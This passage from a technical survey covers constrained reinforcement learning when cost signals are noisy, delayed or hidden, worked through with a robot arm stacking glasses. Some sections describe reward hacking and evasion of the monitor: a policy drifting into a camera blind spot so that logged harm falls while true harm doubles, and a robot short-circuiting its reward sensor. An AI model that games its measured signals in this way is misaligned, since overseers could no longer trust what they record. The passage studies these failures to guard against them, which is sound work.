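The remedy is to average the constraint measurements before applying the cut-off. Liu and colleagues keep a running estimate y of the constraint value and update it with each new measurement, y ← (1 − γ)y + γ × (new measurement). They use y in place of the raw measurement in the formula for w. The gain γ decreases more slowly than the step size of the optimisation, so the estimate can keep up with the changing solution. They prove that the method converges to a correct solution for smooth convex problems when the noise is unbiased and has bounded variance, among other conditions. In the simulated example, x ended at 0.005.

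They also compared methods on problems with four nonlinear constraints, giving each method the same 20,000 noisy measurements. At the higher noise level, the average error in the objective was 0.369 with raw measurements, 0.096 with measurements averaged in groups of four, and 0.005 with the running estimate. The basic update, which has no augmented term, did about as well at 0.006, so the bias is mainly a concern in the augmented form. The raw method never violated a constraint in this test, while the running estimate and the basic update both did so slightly, so a comparison based only on violations would have favored the raw method despite its larger error. Training a neural-network policy is not a convex problem, so the convergence proof does not extend to the arm, although the formula for b(s) does.

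Sensor thresholds cause the same kind of bias one stage earlier. Suppose a contact counts as harmful at 10 N and the sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 N. A harmless 9 N contact will read above the limit 16% of the time, and a harmful 11 N contact will read below it equally often. These errors would balance if both forces were equally common, but a cautiously controlled arm makes many more contacts just below the limit than just above it. With 100 contacts at 9 N and ten at 11 N, the system records about 16 false alarms and misses fewer than two harmful contacts.

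Frequent sampling makes this worse if a single high reading triggers a cost. A sensor that samples 250 times a second takes 25 readings in one of the arm's 100 ms steps. If a 9 N contact lasts for the whole step and the noise is independent between readings, at least one reading crosses 10 N in 99% of cases. Averaging the 25 readings first reduces the noise to 0.2 N and practically eliminates these false alarms. But averaging can also hide real damage, since a 30 N knock lasting 10 ms averages only 3 N over the step.

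### Guarantees that survive

Some guarantees hold even with errors in the record, but it's important to check which cost they refer to. The most basic one follows directly from the update rule. Since the max can only raise λ, every update satisfies

new λ ≥ old λ + η(measured J_C − d)

Adding up K updates and dividing by ηK gives

average measured J_C − d ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(ηK)

If the multiplier λ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 over 1,000 updates with step size η = 0.05, the average measured cost exceeds the budget by at most 0.02. If λ grows more slowly than the number of updates K, the long-run average measured cost meets the budget. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a version of this for teams of agents. They point out that the result neither limits the number of episodes that go over the budget nor proves that training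 converges.

The guarantee applies to the damage that the indicator records, so it also applies to actual damage if the indicator is accurate. With a miss rate of m = 0.4 and no false alarms, a measured average of 2.02 corresponds to about 3.4 true harmful steps. With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.02, the bound remains correct but is uninformative. For a motionless arm, λ rises by 0.1 per update, and dividing by the multiplier's step size of 0.05 gives an allowed excess of 2, which equals the excess that false alarms produce.

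The multiplier can also take its cost from a prediction. Shmueli and Shperberg's agents train mostly inside a learned simulator, and in 17 of 18 runs it predicted less cost than the real episodes produced. With the learned multiplier, the shortfall was 33% on a battle from the game StarCraft and 35% on a simulated running robot. If those predictions drove the multiplier, a shortfall of a third would act like a miss rate of a third, and a budget of 2 would allow 3 harmful steps. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore update the multiplier from real episodes. On the StarCraft battle with a limit of zero, the average cost was 2.05 when the multiplier used measured costs and 2.49 when it used predicted costs, with the same win rate. The difference is in the expected direction, but with three runs each and a standard deviation of about 0.4, it could be chance.

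A limit on the miss rate is enough to restore a guarantee about true harm. If the system misses no kind of harmful step more often than some rate M, the expected observed cost is at least (1 − M)N, whatever the false alarms add. A policy that meets the budget on expected observed cost therefore satisfies

N ≤ d/(1 − M)

With M = 0.4, the arm causes at most 3.3 harmful steps, and with M = 0.9, at most 20. The miss rate can vary between motions as long as it never exceeds M. M is hard to know for motions that the policy learns only after the detector has been tested.

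Optimisation theory also offers bounds that depend only on the size of the error. Abeynanda, Weeraddana and colleagues (2021), in *On the Primal Feasibility in Dual Decomposition Methods*, study subsystems that use multipliers to agree on a shared decision. They assume only that the errors have a maximum size, so the errors may persist and all point in the same direction, as measurement errors often do. The method converges to a neighbourhood of the best solution, whose size depends on the size of the errors.

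The result covers convex problems whose constraints require the subsystems to agree, so it doesn't directly apply to a robot policy. It also gives little reassurance if the maximum error is large. With a 40% miss rate, the measured cost is 1.3 too low at 3.3 harmful steps, but it would be 80 too low if the arm did harm on all 200 steps, and a worst-case bound has to allow for that.

Another approach bounds how much the costs change over time. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, consider a learner whose rewards and costs come from distributions that an adversary may change before every episode. Their algorithm keeps both the lost reward and the total violation over K episodes to the order of √K + C, up to logarithmic factors. The corruption C is the sum, over all episodes, of the distance between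 the average rewards or costs and a fixed reference. Episodes that stay under the limit do not offset violations in the total.

Suppose a smudge on the camera causes a 40% miss rate for one harmful action in one state and lasts for 30 of 1,000 episodes. Each of those episodes adds 0.4 to the total corruption C, so C is 12. This is smaller than √1000, which is about 32, so the smudge makes only a moderate difference to the bound. If the corruption keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, the bound becomes useless.

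A smudge that was there from the first episode adds nothing to C, because the observed costs are wrong by the same amount throughout and the reference that defines C shifts to match. Stradi and colleagues also count violations using the costs the learner observes. Their guarantee therefore protects against a detector that changes, but not against one that has always missed 40% of the breakages.

### Errors that depend on the policy

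If the miss rate varies between motions, the observed cost can fall while the true harm increases. Suppose the arm can fill the front of the shelf or the back, for the same reward. At the front it causes 4 harmful steps per episode, and the camera misses 10% of them, so the observed cost is 3.6. At the back it has to reach past other glasses and causes 8 harmful steps. The gripper blocks the view, so the camera misses 80% of them and the observed cost is 1.6.

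The penalty is 3.6λ for the front and 1.6λ for the back, so the objective favours the back for any λ above zero, and raising λ strengthens that preference. After the switch, the observed cost is below the budget of 2, and λ falls. The training log shows the constraint being met, although the true harm has doubled. Training strengthens whatever motions have a lower recorded cost, so it can move the robot into a blind spot even if the policy has no model of the camera and no intention to deceive.

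Measuring the miss rate at the start would not help. An engineer who found a 10% miss rate at the front and applied it to the later record would estimate about 1.8 harmful steps per episode (1.6/0.9), when the true figure is 8.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how much harm corruption can do when the corrupted signal is the reward. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function that can differ from state to state turns it into the observed reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

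They prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out any method that works well in all cases. Regret is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy for the same environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy, including one that learns from experience, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. A learner therefore behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to a constant, so any gain in one is matched by an equal loss in the other. Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is wrong or the readings everywhere else are.

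The theorem is about rewards, but the argument also works for costs. In one possible world, the arm's damage detector is always right, while in another it records every harmful step as harmless and every harmless step as harmful. If the true harms are also opposite, both worlds produce the same record, so any learner acts the same way in both. Each of the 200 steps in an episode is then harmful in exactly one world, so the learner causes 100 or more harmful steps per episode in at least one of them. No algorithm can therefore promise to stay within a budget of 2 in both worlds, even if each world contains a policy that does.

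The theorem depends on allowing for a sensor that reverses every reading, which no real force sensor does. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because a corruption function without limits removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. The theorem is still useful because it shows that every positive guarantee needs an assumption about the errors. For example, the bound N ≤ d/(1 − M) assumes that the detector does not miss everything.

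Their own positive results assume that some states are known to be free of corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. For the arm, such an uncorrupted state might be an inspection station where a person or a calibrated instrument checks each glass. They reject the more obvious assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because it fails in all their examples. It also fails for missed breakages, since recording 0 for a step with a cost of 1 is the largest possible error for that step.

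Everitt and colleagues also prove that, even with limited corruption and strong simplifying assumptions, a learner that has explicit beliefs about the corruption and tries to correct for it can have close to the maximum regret.

### A rising multiplier that changes nothing

The policy can violate the constraint even when the measured total cost is correct, because it learns which actions to avoid from a separate cost prediction. Shmueli and Shperberg describe a one-step problem in which the multiplier grows without limit while the policy remains unsafe. The prediction does not register the unsafe action's cost, so it gives the policy no direction for reducing that cost.

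For example, suppose the arm chooses between a firm grip and a soft grip once per episode, with a cost budget of 0.1. The firm grip earns a reward of 1 but always cracks the glass, at a true cost of 1. The soft grip earns 0.5 and does no damage. An inspector finds every crack, so the multiplier is updated using the correct total cost. The cost critic learns from camera images that don't show the crack, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both grips.

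As long as the arm uses the firm grip, each update raises λ by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. With a correct critic, the firm grip would score 1 − λ and the soft grip 0.5. Starting from λ = 0, the soft grip would score higher after 12 updates. With the blind critic, the firm grip scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1, whatever λ is. After 1,000 updates, λ is 45 and the arm is still using the firm grip and cracking glasses.

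Shmueli and Shperberg standardise the predicted cost differences before they update the policy, so an error that scales all predicted costs equally, such as halving them, leaves the update unchanged. Errors that differ between situations do change it. In their simulated running robot, where the cost predictions were accurate, the multiplier λ worked as intended. The cost first exceeded its limit of 25, λ rose to 0.64, and the cost fell back under the limit after about 400,000 steps.

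A blind critic and an excessive false-alarm rate both make λ rise steadily, but they need different repairs. One way to tell them apart is to run some episodes with the arm held still. If the observed cost still exceeds the budget, false alarms are the cause. If it drops to zero, the critic is the most likely cause, although the cost would also drop to zero with a detector that raises false alarms only when the arm accelerates.

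## Theory: costs that arrive late

A cost with the right value can still mislead the learner if it arrives late. A delay within an episode distorts that episode's record. A delay that spans several updates of λ, such as the wait for the inspector's evening report, can make training oscillate.

### Delays within an episode

Suppose every cost of the shelf-stacking arm arrives 50 steps late, so a crack at step 100 appears in the log at step 150. As with the crack logged at step 200, the undiscounted total is unchanged, but the discounted total shrinks because each cost gets the lower weight of a later step. At γ = 0.99, each cost keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the weight it would have had without the delay. A budget on the discounted total would then allow 1.65 times the intended harm, about as much as a 40% miss rate would.

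Costs from the last 50 steps arrive after the episode has ended. If the software has closed the record by then, it drops them and each counts as a miss. If harm is spread evenly over the 200 steps, this removes a quarter of the undiscounted total. The miss rate is 0 for the first 150 steps and 100% for the last 50, so an arm that works carefully for 15 seconds and rushes for the last five has no recorded costs. As with the camera's blind spot, training would favour that behaviour.

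The cost critic also fails when the states between an action and its cost don't show that the cost is coming, because it passes predicted cost back one step at a time. If the arm's cameras can't see the crack, the state at step 101 looks the same whether or not the glass cracked at step 100. The critic then predicts the same future cost in both cases, so it assigns no more cost to a rough grip than to a gentle one. Training the critic on the sum of all later costs in the episode avoids this, because that sum is higher on average after a rough grip. But the sum is noisier, because it also includes the cost of every later mistake.

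Delays are difficult to handle because they break the Markov property, the assumption that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) classes delayed feedback as a form of partial observability. It mainly covers robots that receive observations late or whose commands take effect late. The arm here receives observations and moves on time, and only its costs are late.

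### The multiplier as an integral controller

A controller adjusts an input to hold a measured quantity at a target, as a thermostat adjusts heating to hold a room's temperature. An integral controller sets the input from the sum of past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier update is integral control, since λ is a running total of violations that cannot fall below zero.

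Such a controller can oscillate even when every cost arrives without delay. λ rises while the cost is above the budget, so it is at its peak when the cost comes back down to the budget, and the policy keeps moving towards caution. λ starts to fall only once the cost is below the budget, and the process then repeats in reverse. In one of Stooke and colleagues' simulated runs, the cost and λ curves were a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks.

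The mathematics is that of a damped spring. If x stands for the policy's parameters, g(x) for the violation, ∇g for its gradient and α for the learning rate of λ, then in continuous time

x″ + A x′ + α g(x) ∇g = 0

The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget, and A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, damps the motion. The equation has a second derivative because λ changes the direction in which the policy moves, and the policy takes time to move that way.

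Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, works out when the damping is too weak to prevent oscillation. In a simplified model, the policy has one parameter θ, the reward falls by hθ²/2, and the cost changes by c per unit of θ. The loop oscillates if the ratio of the step size for λ to the step size for the policy exceeds h²/(4c²). Default settings in three reference code packages put this ratio between 117 and 167, which makes oscillation likely, although the threshold varies between tasks because h and c do.

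### How much delay the loop can tolerate

To isolate the effect of late costs, we can assume that the policy responds to λ at once and that the response is linear. Let s be the number of harmful steps per episode that one extra unit of λ prevents, and let x(k) now be the distance of λ from its equilibrium value after k updates. If costs arrive D updates late, then

x(k+1) = x(k) − a·x(k−D), where a = ηs

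The deviation dies out only if 0 < a < 2cos(Dπ/(2D+1)).

This limit can be derived by substituting x(k) = zᵏ, which gives zᴰ(z − 1) = −a. At the limit of stability the deviation neither grows nor shrinks, so z = e^(iω) with frequency ω. Equating the magnitudes of the two sides gives a = 2 sin(ω/2). Their phases must also match, and the lowest frequency at which they do is ω = π/(2D+1). Combining the two conditions gives the limit, where each full oscillation takes 4D + 2 updates. The last column of the table comes from a similar calculation and gives the largest a at which λ returns to equilibrium without oscillating.

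| Delay D (updates) | a must be below | Length of a swing at the limit (updates) | Largest a without oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 18 | 0.08 |

Suppose the arm's λ should be 0.6 but is 0.5, and an increase of 0.1 prevents one harmful step per episode. Then s = 10, the arm causes 3 harmful steps per episode instead of 2, and with η = 0.05 we get a = 0.5. Without delay, each update halves the error in λ. With a delay of four updates, λ is correct after two updates, but it keeps rising because the costs still coming in are from before the correction. The true cost falls to 0.25 harmful steps per episode after six updates and climbs to 4.9 after fifteen. These swings would grow without limit in the linear model, but on a real arm they would eventually stop growing because neither the cost nor λ can go below zero.

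Real policies don't respond immediately or linearly. A policy that needs several updates to adapt adds further lag, which usually makes oscillation worse. A policy may also switch abruptly, as the arm in the earlier example did when it changed to the slower motion once λ passed 0.55. If λ has reached 0.575 and the next four updates still use the old cost of 3.5, λ rises to 0.875. Once the updates use the slower motion's cost of 1.2, λ takes about eight of them to come back down, and the arm works more slowly than necessary in the meantime.

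The long-run average is less sensitive to delay than these swings suggest. The bound from the update rule still covers all costs except those from the last D updates, which haven't arrived yet. It is useful as long as λ doesn't grow indefinitely. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) proves that the multipliers stay bounded, assuming, among other things, that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. The proof uses exact average costs that arrive without delay. With a delay, λ could climb for about D more updates before the newer costs brought it down, so it would still be bounded, but the bound would be higher. An arm that alternates between 0.25 and 4.9 harmful steps can therefore meet its budget on average and still break many glasses in a bad week.

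### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues reduce the oscillation by adding two terms to the multiplier, a standard design known as PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). At each update they compute

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the latest violation, I is the running sum of violations (kept at zero or above), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D weight these three terms, respectively. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary method.

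The proportional term lets λ fall while the cost is still above the budget but improving. With K_P = K_D = 0.1, K_I = 0.05 and a budget of 2, a drop in measured cost from 3.5 to 2.5 raises the integral term by 0.025 and lowers the proportional term from 0.15 to 0.05, so λ falls by 0.075. The proportional term therefore adds damping to the spring equation. The derivative term acts before any violation. If the cost rises from 1.0 to 1.8, still under the budget, it adds 0.08 to λ.

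In a difficult task with a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise over a wide range of K_I. In another task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Stooke and colleagues also found that a larger K_I alone made the oscillations smaller and eventually eliminated them, but lowered the reward. Their costs arrived promptly, so a faster multiplier could stop a violation early. In the table, a larger step size causes instability because the costs arrive late, and a faster multiplier makes more changes before any of their effects appear in the record.

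The derivative term also amplifies noise, because it subtracts one noisy measurement from another. A ten-episode average for the arm has a standard error of about 0.45 harmful steps, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.63. If the true cost isn't changing, the whole difference is noise. Because the term ignores falls in cost, its noise averages about 0.25 instead of zero, which is the same cut-off bias as in the augmented Lagrangian. The integral term can settle lower to compensate. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that derivative control may be prone to instability, and they smooth both the proportional and derivative terms. However, smoothing adds delay, since an average of the last five measurements is two updates old.

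PID control was designed here for a policy that responds slowly, and it helps much less when costs arrive late. In the linear loop with D = 4, the best K_P raises the limit on *a* only from 0.35 to about 0.37.

### A late critic with a prompt multiplier

The cost can also reach λ and the policy with different delays. In the packages Baelde examined, λ uses the recorded cost directly, while the policy uses a critic that is trained on recent data and so lags when the world changes. Suppose the effect of the arm's speed on breakages rises and falls over the day as the kitchen gets busier and quieter. Baelde shows that a mismatch between the two signals can make the loop's oscillation grow if this cycle takes about half as long as the loop's own cycle.

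In Baelde's example, the step size for λ is 100 times that for the policy, and oscillations should in theory grow once the mismatch exceeds 0.18. In simulation, they died out at a mismatch of 0.15 and grew at 0.20. If the sensitivity of the cost varies by 30% either way and the critic lags by a tenth of a cycle, the mismatch is about 0.19, just over the threshold. In a test with a neural-network agent, 29 of 50 runs locked into the oscillation with the ordinary multiplier, compared with 2 of 50 with PID control.

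Baelde mainly recommends using the same cost estimate for both updates, which removes this source of oscillation. Any bias in the critic then also affects the multiplier, which is why Shmueli and Shperberg update their multiplier from real episodes instead of predictions. A count of actual breakages can reveal that bias, even if it arrives late.

### A multiplier without a running total

Another approach is to calculate λ afresh from each batch of episodes. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set λ to

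β × (mean cost + weighted mean cost − d)

within a range from 0 to a maximum. The weighted mean gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the cost penalty, and β is a fixed constant. Because the formula adds two cost averages, λ can become positive before the mean cost reaches the budget.

Their analysis covers a delay of one update, in which the policy trains against the λ computed from the previous policy's episodes. The error in this outdated λ is at most β times the change in the combined cost signal between the two policies, so the delay matters little if the policy changes slowly. They also prove convergence when q < 1, where q is the product of two sensitivities: how far the best policy moves when λ changes, and how far λ moves when the policy changes. The distance from equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of q every two updates, or √q per update.

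Without the delay, it would shrink by a factor of q at every update. The delay slows convergence but can't cause instability while q is below 1, because there is no running total to overshoot. The same reasoning would cover longer fixed delays, which would slow convergence further, but Yu and colleagues prove only the one-update case.

The drawback is that λ can stop rising while a violation remains, so training can settle above the budget. The bound on that violation grows as β shrinks, but the convergence condition requires a small β. Reaching the exact optimum requires matching β to the optimal λ, which is unknown in advance.

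The proof also requires finite sets of states and actions, a bonus for randomness in the policy, and a nonzero chance of starting in every state. It guarantees safety only for an extremely small range of β. With the paper's default settings, γ = 0.99 and costs of up to 1 per step, the formula for that range divides by a number larger than e¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas the experiments use β = 0.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still be stable at that value. Stronger evidence for the method comes from tests on a simulated four-legged robot, where it exceeded the budget in 6.7% of logged updates, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary multiplier.

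### Bounds for constrained online optimisation

Online convex optimisation has bounds for longer delays. In each of T rounds, a learner picks a decision from a convex set and later learns the loss and the constraint for that round. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed decision that satisfies every constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Time-varying Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Xiao and Zhang, 2022) studies the case where this information arrives τ rounds late.

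Their method keeps regret to the order of √(τT) and total violation to the order of τ^(3/2)·√T. An earlier method by Cao, Zhang and Poor had the same order of regret and a violation of order τ^(1/4)·T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the newer violation bound is better only when the delay τ is below about T^(1/5), which is ten rounds when T is 100,000.

For the newer method, dividing by T gives an average violation per round of order τ^(3/2)/√T. If the delay doubles, the learner needs eight times as many rounds to guarantee the same average, compared with twice as many under the earlier bound. In both totals, rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, so neither bound rules out the swings described above.

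Liu, Xiao and Zhang assume a fixed delay, convex losses and constraints with bounded slopes, a bounded set of decisions, and at least one decision that satisfies every constraint with a margin. For the arm, standing still would be such a decision if the detector were accurate. With a false-alarm rate of 1% or more, no policy would meet the observed budget with a margin, so the theorem would not apply.

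These results don't carry over directly to neural-network policies, mainly because the expected cost is not a convex function of the network's weights. A tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so the slope at an old decision, even if it arrives late, still gives a valid lower bound on the cost of the current decision. For a neural network, the slope at old weights may not help estimate the cost at the current ones. The theorems also assume that the learner receives the whole constraint function, which gives the cost of every decision it could have made, whereas someone inspecting a robot can report only what broke under the policy that ran.

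*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) studies a problem without constraints, in which the learner sees only the loss of the decision it made. The paper splits the regret into a learning term that does not depend on the delay and a drift term that the delay causes. The drift term is of order √(total delay), and the learning term is of order T^(3/4)·√k, where T is the number of rounds and k is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, and ignoring constants, the learning term exceeds T until T reaches about 10¹², so the bound would be useless for a robot even if a neural policy's cost were convex.

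### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy for a known delay within an episode is to correct the log. If the sensor is always 50 steps late, the software can keep recording for five seconds after the arm stops and move every cost back by 50 steps. This restores the discounted total, recovers the costs from the end of the episode and assigns each cost to the right command. If the delay varies, each cost needs a time stamp from when the event occurred.

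Time stamps also help with an evening inspection, provided that someone can work out from video or force recordings when the glass cracked. If they know only the episode, a model has to learn which step caused the crack. The system can store each step with its cost marked as unobserved and fill in the value later, so a critic that can learn from old data trains on correct costs. But this doesn't make information about the current policy available any sooner for updating λ.

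Waiting for the labels removes the delay from the multiplier loop. The operators freeze the policy, run more episodes with it, and update only when the inspector has finished. The larger batch also reduces sampling noise, to a standard error of about 0.26 harmful steps for thirty episodes. With one inspection a day, however, twenty updates take twenty days, and a policy that is over budget stays over budget until the next inspection.

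Updating λ less often lets training continue while cost reports are pending. If the report comes 30 episodes late and λ changes after every episode, D is 30 and a must stay below 0.05. If λ changes only every ten episodes, D is 3 and the limit rises to 0.45, but there are a tenth as many updates. The largest safe correction per episode is about the same either way, so less frequent updates reduce noise but don't speed up the response. Reducing η also slows the response. In the earlier example with D = 4, η would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.008 to avoid oscillation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general trade-off: a slow multiplier allows violations, and an aggressive one makes the policy too cautious.

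The last option is to add recent history to the state, so that the critic can connect a late cost with the command that caused it. Alves Neto gives the augmented state for a delay of τ steps as

[s(t), s(t−1), …, s(t−τ), a(t−1), …, a(t−τ)]

where s(t) is the state and a(t) the action at step t. This restores the Markov property for fixed or bounded delays but makes the input much larger. For an arm with seven joints and a 50-step delay, the past actions alone add 350 numbers, and the past states would include 50 sets of camera images. A recurrent network, which carries a compressed memory from step to step, avoids storing the full history in the input, but Alves Neto warns that it is harder to train when the relevant event lies far in the past. Both options make sense mainly when the software can't move the costs back to the right step. Neither shortens a delay across updates, because the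 costs of the current policy still haven't reached the multiplier.

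## Theory: hidden states and costs that are never observed

A robot may be unable to see something that determines whether an action will do harm. For example, an arm stacking a shelf may not see a glass behind a cup. This hidden state makes it hard to choose a safe action. The robot may also be unable to see whether harm occurred, such as a crack in the base of that glass. This hidden cost makes it hard to learn which actions are safe and whether the robot is keeping to its budget. Either problem can occur without the other. If an inspector checks every glass, the arm receives the correct cost for knocking over a glass it never saw. If the arm sees the whole shelf but nobody inspects the glasses, it may never find out which ones cracked.

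### Hidden states and beliefs

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP) adds observations to the CMDP. The reward and cost still depend on the true state, but the policy receives only an observation, such as a camera image, and has to act on its history of observations and actions. A belief b summarises that history by giving the probability of each state. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, use the standard update from Bayes' rule after an action a and an observation o:

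b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and the factor in front favours states that make the observation likely. The expected cost of an action is then its cost in each state, weighted by the belief:

C(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) C(s, a)

Suppose a glass stands behind the cup 20% of the time, and a fast reach always knocks it over. The camera software reports "clear" for 90% of empty spaces and 30% of hidden glasses. After a "clear" report, the probability of a glass is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.72), or 0.077. A fast reach then has an expected cost of 0.077, although the actual cost is either 0 or 1. If the belief is correct, these expected costs average out to the true J_C over many episodes, so the arm can stay within its cost budget without ever observing the glass directly.

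Suppose that glare makes the software report "clear" for 60% of hidden glasses, while the belief update still assumes 30%. The true probability of a glass after "clear" is 0.143, so the computed expected cost is 46% too low. If the multiplier used these expected costs, the error would have the same effect as a 46% miss rate.

The camera reports alone would not reveal the error. The software's model predicts a "clear" report 78% of the time, but the camera reports "clear" 84% of the time. A shelf with no glare, and with hidden glasses only 10% of the time, would also produce 84%. An engineer who chose that explanation would lower the expected cost further, to 0.036.

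A robot that works from images can't practically compute an exact belief because there are too many possible states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to compress past images and actions into a short list of numbers, from which it predicts the next image, reward and cost. A cost critic and a policy use that list in place of the belief. The network learns to predict costs from recorded costs, so its predictions reproduce the detector's misses.

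### The 2026 finite-time guarantees

Zaccaria and colleagues prove what a learner without a model of the world can achieve after a finite number of updates. The learner keeps only the last l + 1 observations and l actions, treats each such window as a state in an ordinary CMDP, and applies the usual multiplier method.

The proof needs two main assumptions. One is filter stability, meaning old information gradually stops mattering. If two learners with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by a factor of at least 1 − κ, where κ is between 0 and 1. This assumption would fail if the arm saw a glass at the start of an episode and a cup then hid it until the end, because no later image could replace the memory. The other assumption is that some policy keeps its cost below the budget by a margin.

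Under these assumptions, the bounds on average lost reward and average violation each combine three errors. One comes from estimating the values of each policy, and another comes from stopping after K updates and shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The third comes from forgetting everything before the window. It changes the value of any policy by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

Training against a budget reduced by δ(l) compensates for the history that the window leaves out. Any policy that meets the reduced budget in the window model also meets the original budget in the real problem, but the tighter limit usually lowers the reward.

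This formula can require very long windows. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, δ(l) first falls below 0.1 at l = 11. With five possible observations and four actions, there are about 10¹⁵ windows of that length.

The guarantee covers the average over all the policies produced during training, so the final policy can still exceed the budget. The theorem also assumes that the learner receives the true cost at every step, even though it can't see the state. It therefore applies when the robot can't see a glass, but not when it can't detect the cracks that count as cost.

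The experiments use a 7 × 7 grid in which an agent must reach a goal while limiting its visits to unsafe cells. Instead of its position, the agent sees one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and the label is sometimes random. To measure the effect of partial observation, Zaccaria and colleagues first computed reference policies with full knowledge of the grid's probabilities. At a cost threshold of 0.692, the best policy with full observation earned a reward of 4.16. A near-optimal policy that saw only the labels earned 3.43, 18% less. It tended to go round the edge of the grid, while the policy with full observation took the central corridor. Without the cost constraint, the reward with only labels rose to 3.90, and the cost rose to 1.30.

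The learned policies did not meet the threshold. After 10,000 updates with l = 4, they earned an average reward of 3.33 but exceeded the threshold by 0.237, or about a third. With l = 0, where the policy sees only the current label, they earned 1.60 and exceeded it by 0.682, so their cost was nearly double the allowed amount. Zaccaria and colleagues had not reduced the budget by δ(l), because that requires knowing κ. In a separate test with l = 3, tighter budgets lowered both the cost and the reward.

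### A budget that permits recklessness later in an episode

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) objects to the constraint itself. In its example, a rover can take tunnel A, which offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, or tunnel B, which is safe. Rocks cause damage with a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. A sensor with 80% accuracy reports whether tunnel A is rocky.

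Tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, measured from the start. The optimal policy therefore takes tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although tunnel B is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A better algorithm would not remove this behavior, because the policy correctly solves the problem as stated.

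They replace the single constraint with one at every point in the episode. The expected cost still to come must not exceed the remaining allowance, which starts at d and changes after each action:

new allowance = (old allowance − C(b, a)) / γ

The rover has caused no damage when it reads the sensor, so its allowance is still 5. It must avoid tunnel A if the expected cost is 8 but may enter if the expected cost is 2. If the arm's motions up to step 100 have a total expected cost of 1.6, the arm has 0.4 left for the rest of the episode, assuming no discounting. A low expected cost in other episodes doesn't allow it to exceed that amount in this one.

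The recursive version also makes planning easier because, if any policy satisfies all the constraints, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic. The original problem may require randomizing between a policy that exceeds the budget and one that stays under it.

The recursive constraint still permits some damage, since the rover has a 20% chance of hitting rocks after a favourable report. The constraint also depends on the accuracy of the rover's belief. If the sensor is right only 60% of the time, the expected cost after a favourable report is 4, but a rover that assumes 80% accuracy calculates it as 2. Ho and colleagues' algorithm plans with a known model, so it does not address how a robot could learn that model safely.

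### Monitored decision processes

Research on hidden feedback has concentrated on rewards. In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate process called the monitor determines whether the learner sees each reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the monitor its own states, actions and rewards. For example, a button might switch the monitor on, with a negative reward for each step that it stays on. The environment always produces a true reward, and the learner receives either that reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "no value". The learner still aims to maximise the true total, including rewards it never sees.

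Their convergence results assume a truthful monitor, which may withhold a value but never changes it. The results therefore don't cover random misses, because a missed cost is reported as zero rather than as missing.

We can apply the idea to the arm by replacing the reward with the cost. The inspector is then the monitor, each step returns either its true cost or ⊥, and the budget applies to the true cost. The monitored-MDP papers here don't test this version, since their experiments have no cost budget, so anything we conclude from them about the arm is an inference.

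### What to do with a missing cost

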